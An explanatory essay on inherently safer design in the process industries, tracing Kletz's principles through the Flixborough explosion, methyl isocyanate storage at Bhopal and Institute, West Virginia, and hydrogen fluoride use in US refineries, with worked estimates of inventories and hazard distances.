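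Airlines limit the stored energy directly, and passengers generally need approval to carry a battery above 100 watt-hours, or 360 kilojoules. A smaller battery can still start a large fire. In January 2025, fire burned through the roof of an Air Busan airliner waiting to take off in South Korea, and all 176 people on board escaped. In March, South Korean investigators said the fire might have started in a power bank whose internal insulation had broken down. Most of the heat in such a fire comes from the cabin's contents, so limiting the battery's energy does not cap the total damage unless nothing near the battery can burn.

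### Hazards that the classes leave out

IEC 62368-1 does not assign classes to chemical hazards. IEC explains that no practical classification is possible because national and regional rules on hazardous substances differ from its own approach. The standard instead calls for containing the substance, if necessary with a second container or a tray. It also does not cover the harmful gases from burning equipment, which matter in a battery fire in a small room.

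Button batteries show how a class depends on the route that energy takes into the body. A 3-volt button battery is far below the 60-volt limit and harmless in the hand. If a child swallows it and it lodges in the throat, its current drives a chemical reaction in the wet tissue that can cause severe burns within about two hours. The standard therefore has separate warning, construction and test rules for products containing these batteries.

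Functional safety, which concerns whether a system does its job correctly when people's safety depends on it, is also outside the scope. If the laptop controlled a valve in a chemical plant, it could release a tank of toxic gas by sending the wrong command even if every accessible part were class 1, because the harm depends on what the valve holds back. The companion report notes that covering functional safety would mean adding requirements for computer processes and software, and it leaves the subject to IEC 61508, the general reliability standard for electronic safety systems.

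## Flixborough and the four principles of inherently safer design

The most harm a failure in a chemical plant can do depends on how much dangerous material the plant holds and on the material's temperature and pressure. Engineers used to accept whatever quantities and conditions the process seemed to need, but some began to question this after an explosion at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, on 1 June 1974.

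### Hot liquid in circulation

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, which is used to make a type of nylon. One section of the plant blew air through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors. According to the official inquiry report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), only about 6% of the liquid had reacted by the time it left the chain. The reaction was slow, and running it longer would have made more unwanted by-products. The plant therefore separated out the unreacted cyclohexane and sent it round again, giving the raw material what Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, calls a series of "free rides".

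The mass of liquid in the reactors is

M = Pt/x

where P is the mass converted per hour, t is the time the liquid spends in the reactors and x is the fraction converted per pass. Suppose a plant converts 5 tonnes an hour and the liquid spends an hour in the reactors. At 6% conversion, the reactors hold 83 tonnes. At 30% they would hold 17. Process Engineering's *Flixborough 25 years on* (2000) puts the hot, pressurised cyclohexane in the real plant at about 145 tonnes.

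The cyclohexane was at 155°C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure in the reactors kept it from boiling. When such a liquid escapes, its own heat makes it boil. Each kilogram of cyclohexane releases roughly 160 kilojoules as it cools to its boiling point, and evaporating a kilogram takes about 360 kilojoules. So around two-fifths turns to vapour almost at once, and the violent boiling throws much of the rest into the air as spray.

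The site also stored 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, or about 1,170 tonnes, eight times as much as the process held. Nypro had no licence for this storage, but the inquiry found that it played no part in the disaster. A liquid that leaks at a temperature below its boiling point forms a pool and evaporates slowly.

In March 1974, Nypro found a crack two metres long in the fifth reactor. Its engineers removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bent 20-inch pipe between two flexible bellows. Nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces on it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Two months later the assembly gave way, leaving two openings 28 inches across. The escaping vapour formed a cloud that ignited 25 to 35 seconds later, about 100 metres away, according to ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of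 them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. Far more people would have been on site on a weekday.

Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* estimates that 10 to 15 tonnes of fuel escaped, while ARIA gives 40 to 60. The inquiry estimated that the blast was equivalent to 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT. About 2 to 11% of the fuel's energy went into the blast if 40 to 60 tonnes escaped, and 10 to 43% if 10 to 15 tonnes did. Vapour clouds seldom put more than a tenth of their energy into a blast, so the larger release seems more likely.

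Engineers have argued for decades about why the pipe failed that day. One theory is that water in the system met hot cyclohexane and flashed to steam. Turney reports later laboratory work in which this raised the pressure by almost 4 bar. Knowing the cause matters for preventing a similar failure, but the amount of cyclohexane that could escape was the same whatever the cause.

### Kletz's lecture

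The inquiry blamed the bypass and called the original plant well designed. It also observed that nobody involved in the design had imagined a major disaster happening in an instant. Witnesses suggested adding automatic valves, and tanks into which the reactors could empty after a sudden loss of pressure. The inquiry thought that such additions might sometimes create more danger than they removed, and that money spent on making the original plant safer might often do more good.

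Trevor Kletz turned this into a general argument in his lecture at Widnes on 14 December 1977, which the journal *Chemistry and Industry* published the following May. Designers had put great effort into controlling large inventories without asking whether they needed them. As CEP quotes him, "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design". He asked only that designers of new plants make a low inventory one of their aims, and expected that they would often succeed. He did not want to ban plants with large inventories, and he believed that good design and operation could keep them under control.

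Kletz later set out four strategies, which he called intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* (2015) describes how AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety put them into plainer words in 2007. In the new list, limitation of effects became part of "moderate", and "simplify", which Kletz had also recommended, became the fourth principle.

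| Today's term | Kletz's term | What changes | Effect on the worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize | Intensification | The quantity of hazardous material | Caps it |
| Substitute | Substitution | The material or reaction | Removes one hazard, but may add another |
| Moderate | Attenuation, limitation of effects | The conditions, the form of the material or the layout | Makes it less severe, and sometimes caps it |
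| Simplify | Simplification | The number of parts, steps and chances for error | Usually none |

The last column broadly follows Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, which lists the first three principles as reducing severity and simplification as reducing likelihood. The difference is easy to miss because all four are called inherently safer design. A plant can be inherently safer through simplification without having any limit on the consequences of an accident.

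### Nitroglycerine in small channels

Manufacturers make nitroglycerine by adding glycerol to a mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids. The reaction gives off a lot of heat, and somewhere above 30°C it can run away and explode. In the traditional batch process, operators add the glycerol drop by drop to a cooled vessel of acid. Chemistry World's *Continuous production with microreactors* describes a replacement that produces nitroglycerine ten times faster, with the liquids reacting as they flow through very small reactors.

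Small channels are easier to cool because the heat produced depends on the volume of liquid, while the heat removed depends on the area of the wall. A round channel of diameter d has a wall area of 4/d per unit of volume, which is 4 square metres per cubic metre for a vessel one metre across and 8,000 for a channel half a millimetre across.

It also reduces the amount of material that can explode. Suppose a factory needs 100 kg an hour. A batch vessel that operators empty every hour holds 100 kg by the end of each batch. A continuous reactor in which the liquid spends 30 seconds holds 0.83 kg, 120 times less. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so that distance is about five times shorter for the continuous reactor, and the area within it is 24 times smaller.

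This cap applies only to the reactor. If the product collects in a tank, the tank holds 800 kg after an eight-hour shift, and the worst possible accident is larger than it was with the batch vessel alone. To avoid this, the factory has to use the nitroglycerine as fast as it makes it, or store it in small, separated lots.

Kletz thought that reactors offered more scope for this than any other equipment, because many reactions are slow and need large vessels. Better mixing can speed some of them up. Where the liquid needs a long time to react, a long thin tube can replace a large vessel. He cites a calculation that 20,000 tonnes a year could pass through a pipe 5 centimetres across. The two holes at Flixborough together had about 400 times the area of such a pipe, so a break in the tube would leak far more slowly. But the tube limits only the rate of the leak, and a large tank feeding it can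 go on draining until somebody closes a valve. The force needed to push liquid through the tube limits its length.

### Changing the material or the conditions

Substitution can remove a hazard completely. Kletz describes a plant that purified helium by passing it over carbon cooled to −196°C with liquid nitrogen. Oxygen boils at −183°C, so if the helium contained more oxygen than nitrogen, the cold carbon soaked up the oxygen, and the mixture could explode. Silica gel works less well than carbon, but it cannot burn, so using it instead makes that explosion impossible however much oxygen gets in.

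A substitute material can bring its own hazards or move the original hazard elsewhere. CEP (2023) gives the example of a waterworks that replaces chlorine with bleach. People near the waterworks no longer live beside a stock of toxic gas, but the factory that makes the bleach may need more chlorine. Whether this risk transfer is an improvement depends on how much chlorine each site holds and who lives nearby.

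Moderation keeps the material but makes it less able to do harm, for example by diluting it, cooling it or lowering its pressure. Limiting the temperature of the heat source is also moderation. Suppose a liquid begins to decompose dangerously at 160°C. Steam at 10 bar condenses at about 180°C, so a heater using it needs a control valve and probably an alarm and an automatic cut-off. Steam at 3 bar condenses at about 134°C and cannot heat the liquid to 160°C even if the valve sticks open, as long as the liquid produces no heat and nobody connects the heater to a hotter supply.

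Chemical Processing describes a case where someone did make that kind of connection. A plant fed aluminium chloride powder, which reacts violently with water and burns skin, from a small vessel into a reactor. The pipe between them often clogged, and operators cleared it with nitrogen at 140 pounds per square inch from a nearby hose point. If a valve leaked, the nitrogen could burst the vessel's safety disc and scatter powder over several acres. The company cut the pressure at every hose point within reach to 75 pounds, well below the disc's limit, and added a safety valve so that nobody could turn it up. After several hours of failing to clear a blockage, one operator joined two hoses to reach a 140-pound nitrogen supply further away.

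Limitation of effects includes keeping people away from the hazard. Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that a more distant control room would have saved lives at Flixborough. Limiting effects also includes using stronger vessels, but a stronger vessel can do more harm if it still bursts. A reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch (psi), with a relief disc set to burst at 400 psi and a vessel rating of 600 psi. In December 2007 a runaway reaction raised the pressure by up to 2,200 bar a minute, fast enough to go from 400 to 600 psi in less than half a second. The reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people. Murphy and Ackroyd note that the vessel would have released less energy if it had failed at a lower pressure.

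### Simplifying

One plant found that workers had refitted important relief valves backwards after testing them, because the two ends were identical. According to CEP, the plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only one way round. Chemical Processing describes a cabinet for a 2,300-volt pump supply. Operators were supposed to padlock a tab above the switch before anyone repaired the pump, but they kept padlocking a hasp on the door handle instead, which did not stop anyone from turning the power back on. Training and two signs did not solve the problem, so somebody sawed off the hasp.

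These changes work well and cost little, but they leave the hazard as large as it was. If a start-up takes 20 valve movements, operators get one movement in a thousand wrong, and the plant starts ten times a year, they will make one mistake every five years on average. Cutting the procedure to five movements reduces that to one every 20 years, but each mistake can do as much damage as before. Simplifying does limit the possible harm when it removes a vessel altogether, but then it is also minimizing.

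### Scoring a design

Several scoring systems are meant to help designers choose between processes with different hazards. Dow Chemical's Fire and Explosion Index, which dates from the 1960s, starts with a number for how readily the material burns or reacts, which is 16 for cyclohexane. The assessor multiplies this by one factor for general hazards, such as a reaction that gives off heat, and another for special hazards, including pressure and the quantity of material. An index of 97 to 127 counts as intermediate and one above 158 as severe.

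In a plant like Flixborough, with 145 tonnes of cyclohexane, the quantity adds about 2.2 to the second factor. If the other hazards bring the first factor to 1.5 and the rest of the second to 2, the index is 16 × 1.5 × 4.2, or about 101. With a tenth of the cyclohexane, the quantity adds about 1.1 and the index falls to 74. Cutting the inventory by 90% therefore lowers the index by about a quarter.

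The index also gives a radius within which fire or explosion may damage equipment. For a score of 101 it is about 26 metres, but the cloud at Flixborough drifted roughly 100 metres before it ignited. Dow designed the index to compare units and estimate losses, so the difference is not exactly a mistake, but a low score does not rule out a severe worst case.

Later indices try to measure inherent safety directly. In the early 1990s, Mansfield and Cassidy proposed a "plant friendliness index" in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*. It would score a design concept on the hazards of its materials, their quantities, the conditions they are kept under, and the complexity of the process and its controls. Such an index is useful early in design, when a company has little more than a flowsheet.

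Adding such scores together hides the difference between the principles. If each item gets 0 to 5 points, with 5 the most dangerous, a plant with a tiny inventory and complicated controls might score 1 and 4, and one with a huge inventory and simple controls 4 and 1. Both total 5, though only the first limits how much harm an accident can do. The total depends on how many points a committee gives to toxicity compared with fire, for example, and no experiment can settle that. It also leaves out risk transferred to another site unless somebody scores that site too. A more useful comparison would show the largest possible release for each design separately and use the scores for everything else.

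### Objections and replies

Smaller vessels leave less time to react. At 5 tonnes an hour, a feed tank holding 20 tonnes keeps a process supplied for four hours, and one holding half a tonne lasts six minutes. Operators can deal with an upstream fault in four hours, but with only six minutes they probably need automatic controls. The plant may also shut down and restart more often, and many accidents happen during restarts. However, if the controls fail, the smaller tank can spill only half a tonne, provided that the flow into it also stops. This benefit seems to outweigh the drawbacks where a large spill could kill many people, but not where the material is only mildly hazardous. Batch production can also have advantages, as *Advantages and Limitations of a Nitration Reaction* (2014) notes for drug manufacture, even though continuous reactors hold less and cool better.

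Smaller stocks can also mean more deliveries. Suppose a plant uses 20 tonnes of a toxic liquid a week, keeps up to 60 tonnes and receives one tanker a week. If it could keep only 5 tonnes on site, it would need at least four deliveries a week. If every hose connection has the same chance of leaking, leaks during unloading would happen at least four times as often, while the worst release on site would fall from 60 tonnes to 5. More tankers would also pass people's houses. Some companies avoid the problem by making the material on site and using it at once, as Murphy and Ackroyd say some makers of fine chemicals do with phosgene.

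The most practical objection is the cost of changing an old plant. Mansfield and Cassidy cite an estimate that the conceptual flowsheet can commit up to 80% of a plant's cost, so by the time most safety studies begin, changing the process would mean starting again. New equipment is hard to introduce even in new plants. Kletz's example, Higee, is a compact rotating machine that can replace a tall distillation column and halve the equipment cost. If distillation is a tenth of a project's cost, the saving is 5%, and few managers will risk delaying the whole project for that.

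Some changes can be made without replacing the process. One plant had a silo holding up to 36 tonnes of aluminium chloride next to a tower that washed its waste gas with water. If the tower's drain blocked, water could back up into the silo and produce toxic hydrogen chloride. The company first considered level sensors and an automatic cut-off, then fitted an open funnel in the water pipe, well below the top of the silo, so that any backed-up water would spill on the ground. According to Chemical Processing, this cost far less. The funnel did not reduce the amount of aluminium chloride stored, but it closed off that route for water whatever blocked the drain.

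### Uptake

Companies have been slow to adopt the approach. Kletz searched the literature in about 1990 for "inherently safer design" and found mainly his own papers. In a study sponsored by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Mansfield and Cassidy searched the literature, interviewed chemical and nuclear companies, and found the idea in only a few design practices. Safety specialists knew about it, but the chemists and designers who could have used it mostly did not. Two decades later, Ellis wrote that structured reviews of inherent safety had still not gained the acceptance that hazard and operability studies had. Mansfield and Cassidy suggest that adoption was slow because a company can schedule and budget for a hazard study, while inherent safety was only a concept.

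Companies have made large cuts in their stocks of hazardous chemicals after disasters, notably methyl isocyanate after the 1984 Bhopal release. Some places now require companies to review safer alternatives.

It is harder to say how many accidents the approach has prevented or made smaller. Turney has no doubt that the process industry is much safer than it was in 1974. But since then companies have also introduced formal checks on modifications, moved people away from hazardous units and come under stricter regulation, so the improvement cannot be credited to smaller inventories alone. The published examples come mostly from engineers who were pleased with the results. A fairer test would compare similar plants with large and small inventories over many years, and would also have to count accidents at suppliers and on the roads.

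## Methyl isocyanate at Bhopal and at Institute, West Virginia

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate released from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal, in central India. The chemical was an intermediate, made in one step of the process and used up in a later one. The plant, which belonged to Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, kept a large stock of it between the two steps. Union Carbide's similar plant at Institute, West Virginia, also kept a stock. The Institute plant's owners spent the next 26 years reducing that stock and adding safeguards before they eliminated it.

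### The tank at Bhopal

Methyl isocyanate boils at 39°C, so plants store it as a liquid between −10 and 0°C. It gives off heat when it reacts with water, and once warm it also reacts with itself and heats up further. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at Bhopal that is usually said to have held about 42 tonnes of the chemical. Pressure rose, and shortly after midnight a safety valve opened. The US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the release at more than 40 tons. The vapour is heavier than air, so it stayed near the ground, and many residents ran out of their homes into it.

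Forty tonnes of methyl isocyanate makes about 17,000 cubic metres of vapour. Spread evenly through a layer of air 50 metres deep, that vapour could cover 67 square kilometres at a concentration of 5 parts per million. Emergency planners in the 1990s used 5 parts per million as the level above which an hour's exposure might threaten life.

Estimates of the deaths at Bhopal vary widely. The National Research Council gives more than 3,000 immediate deaths in one place and close to 3,800 in another. The state government of Madhya Pradesh confirmed 3,787. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 over the following 20 years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, but the counts of early deaths also differ, probably because families and officials buried or cremated many victims without recording them.

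The plant had four systems that should have prevented or reduced the release:

- Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved it to another area.
- The scrubber, which neutralises vented gas with a caustic solution, was not operating. Its liquid was warm the next morning, so it may have destroyed a little of the gas.
- The flare tower, which burns off gas, was out of service because of a corroded pipe.
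- The water curtain, a spray meant to react with escaping gas, was corroded and too small for a release of this size.

The four systems were not independent. Investigators blamed poor maintenance, staff cuts, high turnover and a weak response to problems that inspections had found, any of which could disable several systems at once. If each system had been out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, all four would have been out together for about one hour in 18 years. A tank holding one tonne could have released no more than one tonne, even with all four systems out of service.

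### Other ways to make the pesticide

Carbaryl, the pesticide sold as Sevin, needs three ingredients: phosgene, methylamine and 1-naphthol. Overall, the reaction is

phosgene + methylamine + 1-naphthol → carbaryl + 2 hydrogen chloride

Union Carbide's process combined phosgene and methylamine to make methyl isocyanate, then added 1-naphthol to make carbaryl. An alternative is to combine phosgene with 1-naphthol first, which makes a chloroformate, a corrosive compound that evaporates far less readily than methyl isocyanate. Adding methylamine then gives carbaryl without forming methyl isocyanate.

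Both routes need about half a tonne of phosgene for each tonne of carbaryl, so changing the order of the reactions removes the stock of methyl isocyanate but not the phosgene. A plant can also avoid handling phosgene by buying the chloroformate ready-made, as Institute did from 1961 to 1977, but the supplier still has to use it. Sandia National Laboratories classifies outsourcing production as risk transfer.

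The Institute plant switched to methyl isocyanate in 1978 because the chloroformate process was corrosive, wasted more material and had a lower yield, converting 86% of the 1-naphthol compared with 92% in the new process. According to the National Research Council, pressure from new US pollution laws also helped drive the change. The switch helped protect rivers but increased the use of a gas that could kill people miles away.

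A third approach is to make methyl isocyanate only as fast as the next step uses it. DuPont, which had bought the chemical from Institute, began doing this at LaPorte, Texas, in 1985. Its process combines methylamine with carbon monoxide, then oxidises the product to methyl isocyanate gas, which goes almost immediately into the pesticide reaction. If a plant used 45 tonnes a day and the gas spent a minute in the pipes, the pipes would hold about 31 kilograms.

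| Route | Methyl isocyanate on site | Phosgene | Other hazards and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide's process | Up to about 90 tonnes at Institute in 2008 | Made and used on site | Chlorine and carbon monoxide, which make the phosgene |
| Chloroformate | None | Same need, on site or at a supplier | Corrosion, more waste, lower yield |
| DuPont's process | Only what is in the equipment | None | Carbon monoxide; less pure product |
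| Sodium or potassium cyanate with dimethyl sulphate | Some, because it runs in batches | None | Toxic dimethyl sulphate; 1.5 kg of waste salt per kilogram made |
| Diphenyl carbonate | Little if used as a gas, more if purified first | None on site, but suppliers may use it | Large amounts of phenol to recycle or treat |

### The stock at Institute

The Institute plant once stored up to a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of methyl isocyanate, roughly 11 times the amount released at Bhopal. After Bhopal, Union Carbide closed the unit for several months and installed $5 million of safety equipment. The plant's later owners were Rhône-Poulenc, Aventis and, from about 2002, Bayer CropScience. By 2008, the plant stored at most about 90 tonnes, and no other US site stored large quantities.

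The plant kept this much because production could not follow demand. Farmers buy pesticides seasonally, so daily use of methyl isocyanate ranged from about 2 tonnes to 45, a factor of 20. The unit making it could vary its output only by a factor of about three. With a smaller stock, the unit would have had to stop and start more often, and each restart would have added a risk of an accident.

Between 1989 and 1991, Rhône-Poulenc considered giving each of the four pesticide lines its own small generator. A leak from any one of them would have been smaller, but leaks could have started in four places. The company decided that the complications outweighed the benefit.

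Rhône-Poulenc's worst-case estimate at the time assumed that an underground tank released all of its 115 tonnes. Concentrations above 5 parts per million would extend 9 miles (14 km), and those above 0.5 parts per million 28 miles (45 km). If concentration is proportional to the amount released, these figures imply that the danger distance grows roughly as the square root of that amount. In August 2009, Bayer announced that it would cut the maximum stock to 18 tonnes, which by this rule would reduce the distances to about 6 and 18 km. Many people would no longer be in danger, but students at West Virginia State University, whose campus borders the plant, still would be.

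### The explosion of August 2008

The 2009 cut followed an accident in a different part of the plant, the unit that made the pesticide methomyl. An explosion in that unit had killed a worker in 1993. The president of the neighbouring college wrote to the plant manager that a tank holding 30,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate stood within 250 feet of the explosion. In 2008, the plant still had an above-ground methyl isocyanate tank near the unit, and operators refilled it each night through a 2,500-foot pipe.

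That August, Bayer restarted the unit with a new control system and a new residue treater, a vessel that destroys leftover methomyl by heating it in solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, so operators must first fill the vessel with enough solvent and warm it. A safety device blocked the methomyl feed until they had done so, but they bypassed it. Samples of the liquid leaving an earlier stage contained up to eight times the permitted concentration of methomyl, but nobody had time to read the results. On 28 August, a pressure alarm sounded and a colleague sent two operators to check the vents. Eight minutes later the vessel exploded, killing both.

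The explosion threw the 5,000-pound vessel up to 50 feet through pipes and other equipment, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*. The methyl isocyanate tank was about 70 feet from the explosion and held about 6 tonnes. Debris struck the steel blast mat around it, but the tank survived.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) identified failings in hazard analysis, the safety review before start-up, training and emergency planning. The Board also concluded that if the vessel had flown towards the tank and hit the shield just above the tank's top, it might have torn the vent pipe and released the gas. The air monitors for detecting such a leak had been out of order since May. More than 40,000 residents sheltered indoors for over three hours, while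 the company failed to give emergency services timely and accurate information.

The blast mat protected the tank that night, which could be counted as a success for passive protection, but the outcome depended partly on the direction the vessel flew. Moving the tank or doing without it would have given protection against a vessel flying in any direction.

### The National Research Council's study

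After the explosion, Congress paid for an independent study of whether Bayer could do without methyl isocyanate. The Chemical Safety Board asked the Council to review industry practice since Bhopal and the ways of making these pesticides, weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives at Institute, and compare its findings with the owners' assessments. The committee included Hendershot and Paul Amyotte, Kletz's co-author on a handbook of inherently safer design.

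The committee compared four options:

1. Keep the existing process.
2. Use chemistry that does not involve methyl isocyanate.
3. Make methyl isocyanate and use it immediately.
4. Rearrange the equipment to store and move less of it.

None of the options was best in every respect. The existing process produced less wastewater but put the surrounding community at greater risk because it kept a stock of the gas. Making the gas on demand would have removed the risk of a catastrophic release, but it would have required a major redesign and yielded a less pure product. Purity mattered most for aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide that Bayer sold as coated granules. Impurities could spoil the coating and create more dust, which could poison people handling the granules. Purifying the gas first would have meant storing some of it again. A change in purity could also have required the US Environmental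 Protection Agency to approve the pesticide again, and farmers might have switched to rival products in the meantime.

This finding is weaker evidence against the alternatives than it may appear. The committee did not estimate their full costs, because a proper analysis of even one would typically cost millions of dollars, and it relied largely on records from companies that had already rejected the alternatives. The finding also covers the site as a whole, although the best option may have differed between its two products. Aldicarb depended heavily on very pure methyl isocyanate, but Institute had made carbaryl without it for 16 years.

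Bayer told the committee that inherent safety was an integral part of its safety management. The committee found that its use depended on the knowledge of whoever led each review. Bayer and its predecessors had reduced the stock of methyl isocyanate and added many safeguards, but had never systematically assessed the processes against the four principles of inherently safer design. Their comparison of alternatives was a useful start, but it left out factors important to both the company and its neighbours. The records ranged from detailed typed analyses to undated handwritten notes.

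The committee recommended that experts work out how to bring formal decision analysis into such assessments. In one method, multi-attribute utility theory, people score each option on each objective and assign a weight to each objective. Suppose the existing process scores 0.2 for avoiding a large release and 0.9 for clean water, and an alternative scores 0.9 and 0.4. The alternative wins if avoiding a large release gets more than about 42% of the weight. A company and its neighbours may well choose weights on opposite sides of that figure. The method makes that disagreement visible but, like the plant indices, sets no cap.

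The study also identifies a bias in how companies estimate the chance of a disaster. Their models often leave out human error and failures with a shared cause, which makes added safeguards look more reliable than they are. This error largely cancels out when engineers compare two designs with similar safeguards, but not when one design relies on safeguards and the other removes the stock. The comparison then favours keeping the stock.

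### What a cap on one substance leaves out

Bayer gave up methyl isocyanate (MIC) before the committee had finished its work. It did so because of regulation, the market and a lawsuit, after decades of safety reviews had not ended the chemical's use. In August 2010, Bayer agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out aldicarb, and in January 2011 it announced that production would end in 2012. It still planned a final period of production with the smaller stock of MIC, but residents sued in February 2011 and a judge stopped the restart. A court-appointed expert, Sam Mannan of Texas A&M University, examined two release scenarios and concluded that "the probabilistic risk of the MIC process is very low". Four days after he delivered his report, Bayer abandoned the restart, saying delays had made it too late for the 2011 growing season.

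Storing no methyl isocyanate would have limited only one of the site's hazards. In August 1985, shortly after Union Carbide restarted production with its new safety equipment, the plant released 1.8 tonnes of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide intermediate, and methylene chloride, a solvent. The leak sent 136 people to hospital. The explosion that killed two men in 2008 involved methomyl, and would have happened even if the nearby methyl isocyanate tank had been empty.

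A cap on the whole site would have to cover every substance that could poison people and every vessel that could explode, so it would again depend on a complete list. At a 1994 public meeting about the worst accidents that could happen in the valley's chemical plants, local emergency planners named methyl isocyanate, phosgene and chlorine for Institute. None of these had caused the 1985 leak or would cause the 2008 explosion.

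## Hydrogen fluoride in refineries and the law on safer alternatives

Bayer's decision ended the large-scale storage of methyl isocyanate in the United States, but many American oil refineries hold hydrogen fluoride, another toxic substance that can drift for miles. In October 2022, 46 of the country's 155 refineries used it to make high-octane petrol, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022). Other refineries use sulphuric acid instead, which hardly evaporates. No federal rule has made refiners switch, and regulators have disagreed for the past decade about whether refiners should even have to study switching.

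### Why a leak stays near the ground

Petrol with a low octane rating can ignite too early in an engine, which drivers hear as knocking. Refiners raise the rating by blending in alkylate, a liquid made of branched molecules. They make it by reacting isobutane with light gases such as butylene in the presence of a strong acid. The acid is a catalyst, so the reaction does not use it up. It settles below the lighter alkylate and is reused, and the unit needs a large stock of it in circulation.

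Hydrogen fluoride, which refiners also call hydrofluoric acid, boils at about 19.5°C. The unit runs warmer than that and uses pressure to keep it liquid. When it escapes, some of it boils at once and throws much of the rest into the air as fine droplets, as cyclohexane did at Flixborough.

A hydrogen fluoride molecule is lighter than the average molecule in air, but the molecules join into chains and rings, which makes the vapour heavier. Breaking up these clusters and evaporating the droplets in the cloud both absorb heat, so the cloud stays cold and dense. In a refinery, the cloud usually also contains propane or butane, both heavier than air.

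Until 1986, refiners commonly believed that escaping hydrogen fluoride would form a pool, which a dike could hold. Oil and chemical companies then released some of the acid at a test site in the Nevada desert, and it formed a cloud instead. The dikes would have held a pool whatever caused the leak, but refiners were wrong to assume that the acid would form one.

Hydrogen fluoride gas is immediately dangerous to life or health at 30 parts per million. The liquid burns through skin to the bone and has killed people who had it on only 2.5% of their skin.

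### Torrance, 2015

The explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, on 18 February 2015 began in a unit separate from the alkylation unit. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), workers were preparing the idle unit for maintenance when flammable vapour flowed backwards through the equipment into a device that removes dust from waste gas using electrically charged plates. The plates spark in normal operation, and the vapour exploded.

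Debris flew towards the alkylation unit, and CBS News reported in *Feds* that an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) piece landed a few feet from a tank of hydrogen fluoride. The CSB said the tank held tens of thousands of pounds of the chemical, mixed with an additive meant to reduce vapour. Nobody knows how much would have escaped if the debris had hit the tank. ExxonMobil disputed that a release was ever a threat.

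CSB asked ExxonMobil for its data on the additive. The company refused, arguing that the documents were unrelated to the cause of the explosion. CSB went to court, and ExxonMobil handed over the documents in March 2020, five years after the accident.

Three years after Torrance, an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, threw debris about 200 feet and punctured an asphalt tank. The refinery's hydrogen fluoride tank was closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank. Like the methyl isocyanate tank at Institute, it survived partly because of where the debris happened to fly. A hazard study of the alkylation unit alone could easily miss an explosion in another unit, but such an explosion cannot release hydrogen fluoride if the refinery has none.

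### Philadelphia, 2019

At four in the morning on 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow burst in the alkylation unit of the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. The elbow dated from about 1973 and contained far more nickel and copper than the steel around it, so hydrofluoric acid had corroded it faster. Its wall had thinned from 8.2 millimetres to 0.28, while neighbouring pieces had lost less than one millimetre. The refinery measured the thickness of that piping at 141 points, but none was on this elbow.

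The leak was about 95% propane and 2.5% hydrogen fluoride. It ignited after two minutes. The control-room operator then activated a system that drained about 154 tonnes of acid from the unit into a separate drum.

The water cannons meant to wash acid out of the air did not start, because the ignition had cut the control link to their pumps and the backup power supply failed nine seconds later. A supervisor in firefighting gear turned on a pump by hand about 40 minutes after the pipe burst. By then a vessel had exploded and thrown a 17-tonne fragment across the Schuylkill River. The drum that now held the acid was about 60 metres from that vessel.

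The refinery estimated that 2.4 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride escaped from the equipment, of which water captured 0.9 tonnes and 1.5 tonnes reached the atmosphere. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries, and CSB knew of no harm outside the refinery. Federal modellers thought the light wind had helped keep the cloud from reaching the boundary before it caught fire. CSB considered it plausible that different weather and terrain could have produced a hazardous concentration off site.

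If 1.5 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride spread evenly through a layer of air 50 metres deep, its concentration would be 30 parts per million over about 1.2 square kilometres. The 154 tonnes in the drum, if all of it had vaporised, would have produced the same concentration over about 120 square kilometres. More than 117,000 people lived within a mile of the refinery.

### Reducing the vapour

Refiners who keep using the acid have three main ways to limit a release: draining the acid quickly, spraying water, and adding a chemical that makes the acid less volatile. Draining and spraying are active safeguards.

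Water sprays absorb hydrogen fluoride well if they deliver enough water quickly, but the accident that releases the acid often damages them. In 1987 a crane at the Marathon refinery in Texas City dropped its load on an acid vessel, releasing between 14 and 24 tonnes. More than 1,000 people went to hospital with burns and irritation. The crane also damaged a sprinkler meant to control such a release. In 2009 a fire at the CITGO refinery in Corpus Christi nearly exhausted the stored water on the first day. CITGO reported that its sprays had captured 42,000 pounds of acid and missed 30 pounds, but the CSB calculated that about 4,000 pounds had escaped. By the CSB's estimate, the sprays caught about 90% of the acid, not the 99.9% implied by CITGO's figures.

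The additive, a solvent called sulfolane, is a passive measure. It dilutes the acid and makes more of it fall to the ground as liquid. According to documents that the CSB obtained from ExxonMobil, one particular mixture is expected to reduce airborne acid by 50%, or by 89% with a physical barrier around the leak, such as a shroud on a pipe joint.

The higher figure applies only if the leak occurs where refiners expected it, since they put shrouds on joints and pumps. A burst elbow or a tank hit by debris would have no shroud.

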